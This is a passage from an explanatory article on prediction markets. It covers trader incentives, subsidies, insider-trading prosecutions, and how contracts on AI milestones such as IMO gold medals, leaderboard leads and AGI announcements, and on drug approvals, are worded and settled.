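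Informed traders also need uninformed ones to trade with. Crane and Strumpf cite a 1982 theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which implies that rational traders who start from the same assumptions won't trade with each other. Suppose two AI researchers both think the chance of AGI by 2029 is 60%, and each knows that the other trades only for profit. If one offers to buy at 62 cents, the other should wonder what the buyer has learned and hold on to the contract. Other economists showed in the 1980s that "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to information, make trade possible. Informed traders can profit from them, which pays for research.

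Kalshi's 2024 election contracts had plenty of noise traders. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns of any group. Those who made more than 5,000 trades put 64% of their money in the main contract on Donald Trump, had the best returns and accounted for 79% of the volume. Millions of people care who becomes president and will bet on it for fun, but far fewer want to do that with a technical question that settles in 2029.

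Limits on winnings seem to reduce accuracy too. PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race, worse than the uncapped exchanges but better than the models. A contract with $325 to win has the same drawback, since even a well-informed trader can't make much from it.

### What a subsidy buys

One remedy is for a sponsor to supply the money that noise traders would otherwise lose. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for this purpose, a program that will always buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Its best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If it has sold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the price of the next "yes" is

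price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means traders must buy more contracts to move the price. Raising the price from p to r costs a trader b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

Suppose b is $1,000, the price is 50 cents and an expert thinks the true chance is 60%. The expert can push the price to 60 cents by spending 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.4) = $223, which buys about 405 contracts. If the 60% estimate is right, those contracts pay $243 on average, for an expected profit of $20. The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $693.

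An expected profit of $20 won't attract an expert. To offer $1,000 for the same insight, the sponsor would need to set b at about $50,000 and risk losing up to $35,000. The sponsor would lose that much only if traders pushed the price all the way to the right answer before settlement, but would have to keep the money available until then. This might be a reasonable price for a government department that needs the forecast. An exchange would have to recover any loss from trading fees, which are small on a question that few people trade.

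A sponsor can instead pay people to keep bids and asks close together. This makes trading cheaper, but it rewards traders for posting offers whether or not the offers are accurate. An exchange can also pay interest on open positions, which reduces the cost of waiting but doesn't provide anyone to trade against.

### When a trader may know the answer

Human market makers also post prices to buy and sell, and they earn the spread between the two. Their main risk is adverse selection, meaning that the people most eager to trade with them know something the market maker doesn't.

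Suppose a contract pays if an AI company releases its next model by Friday, and the market maker thinks the chance is 50%. A hundred traders are equally likely to place the next order. Ten work at the company and know whether the model will be released by then. The other 90 are guessing, so half of them want "yes" and half want "no".

If the release is coming, the ten insiders and 45 of the guessers want "yes", which is 55 of the 100 traders. If it isn't, only the 45 guessers do. A "yes" order therefore raises the chance of a release from 50% to 55/(55 + 45) = 55%. A market maker who sold "yes" at 50 cents would lose 5 cents on the average trade, so the break-even price is 55 cents. By the same reasoning, the market maker can pay at most 45 cents for a "yes" contract. The spread is 10 cents even though the market maker makes no profit.

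The guessers pay for this, and some will decide that 55 cents is too much for an even chance at a dollar and leave. The next order is then more likely to come from an insider.

| Guessers | Insiders | Share who know | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| 40 | 10 | 20% | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents |

The 9-cent spread on the AGI contract probably arose because professional market makers didn't think the contract was worth their time, and the few people posting offers left a wide margin for their own uncertainty. Insiders are an unlikely explanation. When the chance is 50%, the spread equals the share of traders who know the answer, so about 9% of traders would have to be insiders, and hardly anyone in 2026 could know what companies would announce by the end of 2028.

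### Inside information about AI companies

Short-dated contracts on AI companies are different because employees can know a release date weeks ahead. OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction market trading. Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, told staff early in 2026 that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

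The same report counts 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events across 60 wallets, the cryptocurrency accounts that Polymarket's users trade from. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 shortly before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the owners had inside information, because anyone acting on a rumour might also open a new wallet to hide the trade.

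Prosecutors have brought one case against an employee of a large AI developer, although the bets weren't about AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, of using confidential company data to trade on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, press release, 27 May 2026). Prosecutors allege that he staked $2,754,092 and made about $1.2 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025. He is charged with commodities fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry a maximum of 20 years each.

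According to The National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, he allegedly traded more than 20 contracts related to Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches. If every bet won, he paid about 70 cents per contract on average. An insider can make a lot of money without long shots by buying contracts at 70 cents that are certain to pay a dollar.

Google said the engineer had used a tool available to all its employees, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). If so, any of them could have looked up the answers. Polymarket said it had flagged the trader and worked with the authorities. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was only gambling.

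In the first prosecution of this kind, a soldier named Gannon Ken Van Dyke is accused of betting on Polymarket using classified information about the US operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in January 2026. Prosecutors say he staked $33,034 and made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty, and Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită* reported that jury selection was due to start in early December 2026. His lawyers say he couldn't have known the trades were illegal, because nobody had faced such a prosecution before.

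His case has produced the clearest statement of the law so far. On 26 October 2026 the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss it, according to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The court ruled that the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures trading, covers trading on misappropriated information, meaning information the trader had a duty to keep confidential. It left for trial whether Van Dyke's contracts were "swaps", a category that brings event contracts under the CFTC's authority. If they weren't, the commodities charges might fail, though he also faces wire fraud and money laundering charges.

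Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) treats the Google case as confirmation that the authorities' theory extends from government secrets to corporate information. The National Law Review lists product-release dates among the risky types of information. An employee who bet on an AI company's confidential launch date would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. The theory doesn't cover someone who works out the date from public clues.

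Exchanges also enforce their own rules. Kalshi found that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on contracts about his videos with almost perfect results. It suspended the editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal authorities, and his employer then fired him, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether insiders make prices better

The argument for allowing insiders to trade is that they make prices more accurate. If ten employees know that a model will launch on Friday and buy contracts on that date until the price reaches 95 cents, everyone who sees the price learns that a Friday launch is likely. Gizmodo reports that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal".

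Military contracts suggest that information does reach the market this way, though late. *Prediction Market Odds* (Frances, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 400,000 settled Polymarket contracts by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group. The group examined bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35 cents. These bets paid out 14% of the time across the platform, but 52% of the time on military and defence contracts. Larger accounts and automated services appeared to copy the successful wallets, which would make the price more accurate. But before the copying started, the price implied a probability below 35% for outcomes that happened about half the time.

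The argument against insider trading is that it drives other traders away, as in the market maker's table. An insider's profits come from people who didn't know the answer. If ordinary traders expect this, they will leave, and informed outsiders will have nobody to profit from. The exchanges have reason to worry, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes their rush to curb insider trading.

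For AI milestones, the second argument is stronger when the deadline is far away. Employees know their company's plans for the next few weeks or months, but nobody has inside information about whether AI will reach a milestone in 2030. Insiders therefore make the price more accurate near the deadline, when a forecast is least useful, and drive away traders who might have made it more accurate years earlier. Contracts on company announcements are partly an exception, because executives can decide to announce AGI and would know before anyone else.

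### Manipulation

A manipulator trades to move the price, perhaps to create a headline or impress investors. In a busy market this is expensive, because other traders can profit by correcting the price. On the AGI contract, an offer to buy one contract would have moved the midpoint by 4 points, and correcting the price would have earned someone a few dollars at most.

Large bets are easily mistaken for manipulation. Crane and Strumpf recount that before the 2024 election, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested manipulation was probably behind Trump's high price on Polymarket. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the identity and motive of the trader involved were known.

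Traders can also influence the outcome that a contract settles on. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University of about 16,000 Polymarket contracts on Bitcoin's price over five-minute periods. The researchers found bursts of Bitcoin buying or selling in the last seconds before settlement, followed by sharp reversals. Traders with large positions could push Bitcoin's price just far enough to collect on their contracts, then let the price reverse. The researchers estimated that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. The pattern largely disappeared in 15-minute contracts.

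A trader can buy Bitcoin to push its price past a contract's threshold, but an AGI contract has no underlying asset to buy. The closest equivalent in AI is a contract that settles on a public leaderboard, where a trader might try to influence the votes.

### Software as a trader

Automated traders already seem to do much of the trading. The Kalshi accounts with more than 5,000 trades made them in about a month. That is more than 150 trades a day, which is hard to do by hand. Most of these programs probably react to prices and news without independently estimating the odds, like the services that copy successful wallets.

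AI agents that research a question and then bet on it are a more recent development. The Asterisk essay, written by the head of FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, says the company was the first to put AI traders into a play-money market, in January 2024. These traders used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are now far out of date, and still outperformed most human traders. Play-money results may not carry over to exchanges where professionals bet real money.

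AI agents could help most on thin contracts. If an agent can research a question for a few dollars, even a $325 pot may be worth pursuing. The agent would still need someone to trade with, and agents that use the same few models and read the same news are likely to reach similar estimates. Their trading might remove obvious errors, such as the April and July 2028 prices for an AGI announcement, but add little new information about when AGI will arrive.

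The Asterisk article raises the possibility that people could bypass the market by asking an AI model for a probability, without worrying about insider trading or a shortage of traders.

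## How AI milestones are written into contracts and settled

A contract pays when somebody rules that events have met its resolution criteria. Its price therefore estimates the chance of that ruling, which can differ from the chance that the milestone arrives. Let m be the chance of the milestone by the deadline, h the chance of a "yes" ruling if it arrives, and f the chance of a "yes" ruling if it doesn't. Leaving aside interest and bias, the price should be

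price = m·h + (1 − m)·f

With m at 60%, h at 50% and f at 5%, the contract is worth 0.30 + 0.02 = 32 cents. Even if every trader were perfectly informed, a reader who took the price as the probability of the milestone would underestimate it by 28 points. Heavier trading would not help, because 32 cents is the correct price under the contract's rules.

### Where the wording and the milestone part

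Most contracts name a proxy for the milestone, such as a leaderboard rank or a medal. If the proxy is easier than the milestone, f, the chance that the contract resolves Yes when the milestone has not been reached, rises. If the proxy is harder, or just different, h, the chance that the contract resolves Yes when the milestone has been reached, falls.

The rules may also name a resolution source that never issues a decision. A committee can lapse, or a prize fund can set conditions that the strongest AI companies don't want to meet. The contract then eventually settles as "no" because nobody has declared that the event happened.

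Deadlines cause trouble because companies often finish something before they announce it. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, ended on 20 July. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes the AI company Harmonic as saying the organisers had asked it to hold its results until 28 July. A contract on Harmonic's result with a 25 July deadline would have settled differently depending on whether the performance or the announcement counted.

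The last common fault is a word that the rules don't define. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. Polymarket had the same problem with a contract on whether its own American exchange would launch by the end of 2025, on which traders had bet more than $59 million (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025). The company opened the exchange to a small group of testers in November, but it was unclear whether this made the exchange "live", and the question went to a vote in early December.

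AI companies release models in stages too. Google said it would give its 2025 Olympiad model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before offering it to paying subscribers. A contract on the model's "release" would need to specify which of those steps counts.

### Settlement on Kalshi

Kalshi files written terms for its contracts, and its staff apply them. Kalshi's *IMOAI* sets out the terms of a contract on AI and the Olympiad. It pays if an AI wins either of two prizes before a stated date, and its resolution sources are the committee of one prize and the sponsor of the other. The procedure runs as follows:

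1. A qualifying event occurs, or the deadline arrives.
2. After a qualifying event, trading stops at the next 10 a.m. in New York. Otherwise it stops just before midnight on the day before the deadline.
3. Staff check what the named sources have documented by 10 a.m. on the expiry date. Later revisions don't count.
4. Kalshi pays by the following day unless it reviews the outcome, which it may do at its sole discretion.

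Kalshi's staff have to use judgement early, because trading can't stop for a qualifying event until somebody decides that one has happened. Traders get a quick answer from an identifiable company under federal supervision. The drawback is that Kalshi decides how to resolve ambiguities in contracts it wrote itself.

### Settlement on Polymarket

Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on Polymarket's disputes. A contract on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May went through every stage in June 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June.

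1. Someone proposed "no". A proposal stands unless a challenger puts up a bond to dispute it within a set time.
2. A trader challenged it. Someone proposed "no" again, and another challenge followed.
3. The second challenge sent the question to UMA holders, who have 48 to 96 hours to vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they own.
4. Voters could choose "no" if the announcement had to come before the deadline, "yes" if the sale itself was enough, or "too early" if the rules were too vague.

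Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that the "yes" price fell below one cent once the dispute escalated. People who had correctly predicted the sale were about to lose nearly everything they had bet.

Polymarket argued that there was no confirmation of the sale from the company, the blockchain or credible news reports before the deadline. Requiring confirmation by the deadline is workable, since a contract with a date needs evidence by some date. But Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports that Polymarket added the note requiring confirmation after the conflict arose. By then most of the money had traded, and several traders accused Polymarket of changing the rules after the fact. Their complaint seems fair, because the contract was about a sale and a buyer had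 little reason to forecast the date of a regulatory filing.

The voters also attract criticism. Token holders can vote on disputes over their own bets. A Wall Street Journal analysis, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts over the preceding year. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

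UMA's defenders argue that its incentives encourage accurate votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so voters benefit from choosing the answer they expect others to choose, and the true answer is the obvious choice. Token holders also profit if people trust the system. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few people who had lost bets.

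According to Astral Codex Ten, platforms have mostly handled disputes as well as possible, but it describes one breakdown. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States didn't count as an agreement. In March, some "yes" holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the system with requests to settle on "yes". Crypto Valley Journal describes a questionable ruling that month on a $7 million contract, when one participant held 25% of the voting power.

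Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. The rate is probably higher for AI milestones, because match results and cryptocurrency prices rarely leave room for argument. The company has since rebuilt its system. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that new contracts were due to move on 2 November to software that can also take results from Chainlink, a data service for blockchains, and from other sources. Proposed results are still being challenged. In early December, a contract on old Bitcoin wallets went to final review after two "yes" proposals were disputed, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

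### The Olympiad contracts

Olympiad contestants have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve six problems worth a total of 42 points. In 2025, gold required 35 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. People had been forecasting an AI gold medal for years, and exchanges needed someone to certify one.

Polymarket and Kalshi chose the same two bodies. One was the IMO Grand Challenge, a project started by the computer scientist Daniel Selsam and others. Its page proposes preliminary rules under which the AI would receive the problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and answer in Lean too. The AI would have to be open-source, and its makers would have to release it before the contest begins.

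The other body was the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which the trading firm XTX Markets funds. The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first AI to perform at gold level in an AIMO-approved competition. It requires teams to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters to be eligible for its prizes, so a company that wants to keep its commercial model private has good reason not to enter.

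Lacker (2020) asked on the Grand Challenge's forum, in a thread titled *Current status?*, how the project was going. In January 2023 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who sat on the committee, replied that as far as he knew it was not active. Selsam, the project's founder, added that he now thought formal proof was the underdog, because models that write in ordinary language would improve through scaling alone. So more than two years before the 2025 contest, he expected AI to reach gold by a route that the proposed rules excluded.

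On 19 July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language within the human time limits. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes the company's account, in which three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the grade. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, 35 points, and the Olympiad's president confirmed its score. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) described this as the first time AI systems had passed the gold threshold.

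On the day of Google's announcement, Thaman (2025) wrote on the Grand Challenge forum, in *gdm claims gold medal*, that the result probably didn't qualify because the model was proprietary. Others pointed out that the model hadn't used Lean. One user suggested that the committee relax both requirements, because the Olympiad's graders had verified Google's proofs. Buzzard refused, saying that the purpose of the challenge was to promote open-source methods and proof-checking software. OpenAI had turned down the organisers' offer of a Lean version of the problems.

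Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, shows that 929 traders traded about $1 million in the 2025 contract, with the last trades at 0.1 cents for "yes". The contract's first sentence provided for payment if any AI won a gold medal at the Olympiad, but the sentences naming the two bodies determined its value.

Traders on Kalshi had even more reason to misread their contract. The public page for *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* said the contract would pay if an AI won the gold medal, and named the two bodies only as verifiers. The filed terms required an AI to win one of the two prizes. Neither had a winner by the end of 2025, so the filed terms pointed to "no" despite the July results. Trading in the contract totaled $88,019.

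A Manifold user had anticipated the problem. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* mentioned the Grand Challenge but had its own rules. The AI could write in Lean or in ordinary language, had to keep to the human time limits, and could not use the internet. A reliable publication also had to report the result within a month. Google's result met these rules. One Manifold trader had noticed that the price was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold, and another guessed that the real-money questions were about open-source AI. Much of the gap may have come from this difference between the questions. Manifold's price had dropped to about 40% by the eve of the announcements, according to a commenter on OpenAI's claim.

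A second Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, settled "no" on 29 July, although a professor in California said he had got a gold-level performance from Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro. The question's creator relied on an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold, and suspected that knowledge of the solutions had shaped the professor's method. The creator promised to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts did as well on the 2026 problems.

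In November 2025, four months after Buzzard's refusal, Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 that used the same two sources. It was trading at 82 cents in June 2026, according to Struct. The following month, Huawei and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded the AI solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

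The price of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* had fallen to 15% by 23 August, with a total volume of $10,014. Buyers at 82 cents had probably expected the July results to settle the question, but the contract had not paid out. Commentary on Polymarket's page attributed the low price to the contestants' age limit and the lack of an official AI entrant, neither of which is in the rules. The contract runs until 31 December. A narrower contract, on whether an AI would win the AIMO's $5 million before August, was near zero in June, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

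| Contract | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 | An AI wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize | Last trades at 0.1 cents for "yes" |
| Kalshi, before 2026 | The same, in the filed terms | Filed terms pointed to "no" |
| Manifold, any AI | A gold-level score, reported within a month | Google's score met the rules |
| Manifold, public model | The same from a model available before the contest | Settled "no" on 29 July 2025 |
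| Polymarket, 2026 | The same two bodies as in 2025 | 82 cents in June, 15 cents in August |

In the terms of the formula, m turned out to be 1 in both years and h was close to 0.

Even a contract that had paid on the gold medals would have been weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25 and the one they missed at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below, so the same models might have missed gold on a more typical set. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance, because the models had a single attempt at each problem and made no logical slips in five.

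### Contracts on the best model

Contracts on which company has the best AI settle on a leaderboard that is updated regularly whether or not anyone is betting, so they avoid the problem of a source that publishes no result. In June 2026 Struct listed a Polymarket contract on Anthropic having the best model at the end of the month at 89 cents, with $1.85 million traded. The equivalent contract for OpenAI was at about 3 cents. Other contracts covered individual models, including one on whether a particular version of Claude would lead on 13 June.

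A contract on which company has the "best" AI model has to define "best" in detail. Arena, the usual source, publishes several rankings for different uses and can adjust the scores to remove the advantage of longer or more elaborately formatted answers. This adjustment, called style control, can change which model leads. Polymarket's contracts in 2025 used the text ranking with style control off. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first in the alphabet won, which favoured Anthropic over Google and OpenAI. The rule was arbitrary, but it was better than none because traders could account for it in their prices.

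Narrow leads matter more than ties. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so when the leader is ahead by g points, voters are expected to prefer its answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)). A 10-point lead gives 51.4%. That difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 4,800 direct comparisons, and an ordinary user would hardly notice it. The contract still pays a dollar for the leader and nothing for the runner-up. A price of 89 cents on one company can therefore mean that traders are confident of a small lead.

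A ranking of public models also leaves out models that companies have not released. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release anything with its Olympiad model's mathematical ability for several months. During that time, a contract on the best public model could not reflect the Olympiad model's ability.

Checking the ranking at a single moment is also risky because Arena might add a new model an hour later, correct an error or change its method, and a trader might influence votes just before the check. In August 2026, Polymarket reduced the risk of such manipulation in its short Bitcoin contracts by settling them on an average price over 30 or 60 seconds, which makes a brief push less effective, according to Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine*. Averaging a leaderboard over a week would also make brief manipulation less effective,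 although a model that took the lead on the last day might then lose.

### Contracts on a company's announcement

When nobody can measure a milestone, an exchange can instead list a contract on whether a company claims to have reached it. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2029 works this way. A statement is public and dated, so no committee has to decide what general intelligence is.

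When a contract settles on a company's announcement that it has built AGI, the price combines beliefs about technology with beliefs about publicity. Suppose one trader sees a 30% chance of real AGI by the deadline, a 70% chance that the company would announce it, and a 20% chance of a false or premature claim if there is no AGI. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35 cents to this trader. It is also worth about 35 cents to a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 5%, agrees on the 70%, and puts the chance of a premature claim at 33%. The two have no reason to trade with each other, although their estimates of the chance of AGI differ sixfold.

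The phrase "any company" also raises the risk of an exaggerated claim. If 20 companies each had a 2% chance a year of making one, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in three years would be 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. Rules that accept only a few named companies reduce this risk but would miss a breakthrough elsewhere.

Executives have reasons to time or avoid a declaration of AGI, since it might attract investors or invite regulation. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. A prediction market contract on the declaration would need to specify whether OpenAI's announcement is enough or whether the panel has to agree.

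Vague statements about AGI are more likely than a formal declaration. A chief executive might say in an interview that a model is "AGI by some definitions", and staff or token holders would have to decide whether that counts. The way people use a word can also change before a contract settles, and few people expect "AGI" to mean the same thing in 2028 as it does now. Usage changed during a notorious Polymarket dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most news organisations declined to call his jacket at the Pope's funeral a suit, and the voters ruled "no". Journalists later began using the word for his outfits, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on "no" again.

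### What good wording costs

Much of the trouble in these cases was avoidable, but each remedy has a price.

| Feature | What it would have prevented | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A source that already publishes results, with a backup | Waiting for a dormant committee | Restricts contracts to what somebody measures |
| Definitions and borderline examples for key words | Disputes over "live", "suit" and "permanent" | Longer rules, which fewer traders read |
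| Separate dates for the event and its confirmation | The Strategy dispute | Money stays tied up for longer |
| Stated test conditions | Arguments over which gold counts | May exclude an achievement by an unexpected route |
| An average over a period | Last-minute influence on a ranking | May include changes after the intended date |
| No new conditions once trading starts | Complaints of moved goalposts | Drafting mistakes stay in force |

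A grace period for reporting results costs traders little. Manifold's rules gave news organisations a month to report a result. At 4.5% annual interest, a trader loses about 0.4 cents for each dollar tied up for an extra month.

Test conditions are harder to get right. The mathematician Terence Tao listed ways a team leader could make an Olympiad far easier without solving anything for the students, such as giving them several days per question, letting them work together or submitting only their best attempts. He also noted that a team could withdraw if it did badly, and nobody would know it had entered. Joseph Myers, who was trying to revive the Grand Challenge, had proposed on its forum in January 2023 that entrants finish training before the contest and declare their participation in advance, and that outsiders be able to verify the marks. A model writing in ordinary language could in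 principle meet most of these conditions, which concern honesty. The contracts differed from the milestone because of the requirements for Lean and open-source code, which concern how the AI works.

The alternative to detailed rules is a trusted judge who follows the spirit of the question. Manifold's question writers can act as judges, and one of them could offer to compensate the losers if the ruling proved wrong. That promise would be expensive for an exchange with $1 million at stake. Traders who can't predict how a judge will interpret a question will also want a discount for the risk.

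An exchange can split a vague milestone into several contracts. For the Olympiad, one could pay when a company reports a gold-level score, another when the organisers confirm one, and a third when an open-source model achieves one. Each price would then reflect the probability of a clearly defined event, and the differences between prices would show how much that probability depends on who certifies the score and whether the model must be open source. But the 2026 contract attracted barely $10,000 in trades by late August, which would be about $3,300 each if split evenly among three contracts.

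## Markets on clinical trials and drug approvals

A drug approval is easier to define in a contract than general intelligence or the "best" model, because the FDA sets a target date for each decision and notifies the company by letter. The earlier steps are also standard. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If phase 3 goes well, the company files for approval.

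### Kalshi's pilot, Polymarket and Endpoint Arena

By early May 2026, Kalshi had listed a few drug contracts, including two on Compass Pathways' psilocybin treatment. Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech* reported that less than $50,000 was at stake across all of the exchange's biotech contracts. On 16 July, Kalshi began a pilot with AppliedXL, a company that uses AI to monitor public records on drugs. The Spokesman-Review's *Kalshi will offer sports-style betting on drug trial results* reported 13 new contracts, including some on FDA decisions about drugs from Sanofi and Gilead Sciences.

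According to Kalshi's announcement, the pilot covers only late-stage trials, contracts are listed only after a trial has finished enrolling patients, and traders must verify where they work. Each contract names a public document as its resolution source, which can be an FDA approval letter, the record of an advisory committee's vote, or the trial's main goal (its primary endpoint) as registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Before trading opens, AppliedXL decides how to interpret the document.

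Kalshi alone makes the final ruling on how its markets resolve, according to Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot* (2026). AppliedXL also sells investors its own estimates of drugs' chances of success, so its clients may have a financial stake in outcomes that AppliedXL analyses for Kalshi.

An approval letter is enough to settle a contract on whether a drug was approved. A contract on a trial's outcome needs evidence that the drug met the trial's goal, and a registry entry made before the results only records what that goal was. Companies are supposed to post results on the registry later, but Kalshi cites FDA figures from April 2026 showing that about 30% of the trials required to report had posted nothing. A trial contract may therefore depend on a press release or a conference talk, the kind of evidence the pilot's designers wanted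 to avoid.

One of the opening contracts was on whether AR1001, a daily Alzheimer's pill from the Korean company AriBio, would meet its primary endpoint in a phase 3 trial called POLARIS-AD. AriBio (2026) announced the results on 16 November. Both primary analyses compared the change in a dementia score over 52 weeks. Across all 1,535 patients, those on the drug did 0.11 points better than those on placebo, with a p-value of 0.40, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least that large 40% of the time. Among the 604 patients who weren't taking older Alzheimer's drugs, the gap was 0.44 points and the p-value was 0.0266.

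The usual p-value threshold for success is 0.05, but a trial with two chances to succeed has to divide it. AriBio's threshold was 0.03 for the smaller group and 0.02 for the whole trial, and success in either was enough, according to a Korean news report, *아리바이오 '먹는 치매약', 임상 3상 1차 목표 달성⋯악화 31% 늦춰* (이, 2026). The drug met its goal by a margin of 0.0034 and would have missed both thresholds if AriBio had swapped them.

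Kalshi's advertised question included none of these details, which a trader needed to price the contract. One public clue was that AR1001 had also missed its goal across all patients in an earlier trial while appearing to help those taking no other Alzheimer's drug (NeurologyLive, 2025). A high price on "meets its primary endpoint" could have been accurate and still a poor guide to whether the pill helps most people with Alzheimer's.

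Polymarket sells its drug contracts only on its international site, according to UA.News' *US senators appeal to HHS over drug development betting*. Orrery's *FDA approves Axsome Therapeutics' AXS-05?* (2026) reproduces the long rules of its contract on a treatment for agitation in Alzheimer's patients. The FDA's target date was 30 April, and the contract allowed two more weeks. Accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on indirect evidence of benefit, counted as "yes". The price on 25 April was 72 cents, with an 11-cent spread and no trades in the previous 24 hours. Two days earlier it had jumped 49 points within an hour.

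Kalshi's rules for ivonescimab, a lung-cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, count a full or accelerated approval as "yes" and a "conditional" one as "no". Polymarket's rules count conditional approvals as "yes". The FDA has no formal category of conditional approval for human drugs, and the phrase often means accelerated approval, so a single FDA letter could in principle settle the two exchanges' contracts in opposite ways.

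A third venue, Endpoint Arena, covers only clinical trials. It was still using paper trades, with no real money at stake, when Fierce Biotech profiled it. It concentrates on phase 2, where most drugs fail, and an AI model sets the opening odds from public information. Its chief executive, Michael Fischer, thinks markets would encourage people to become experts on particular trials.

Trading volumes remain small. DeFi Rate's low monthly figure for Kalshi's health contracts dates from four months into the pilot, although Kalshi may list some drug contracts under science and technology instead. On Polymarket, a 2025 contract on the heart drug aficamten attracted 38 traders and $8,000, and another on the metabolic drug sepiapterin attracted 20 traders and $7,000, according to Struct. The exception is retatrutide, Eli Lilly's experimental weight-loss drug. Polymarket's contract on its approval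 in 2026 had drawn $569,400 by June, according to CoinRithm (2026).

### Prices before two refusals

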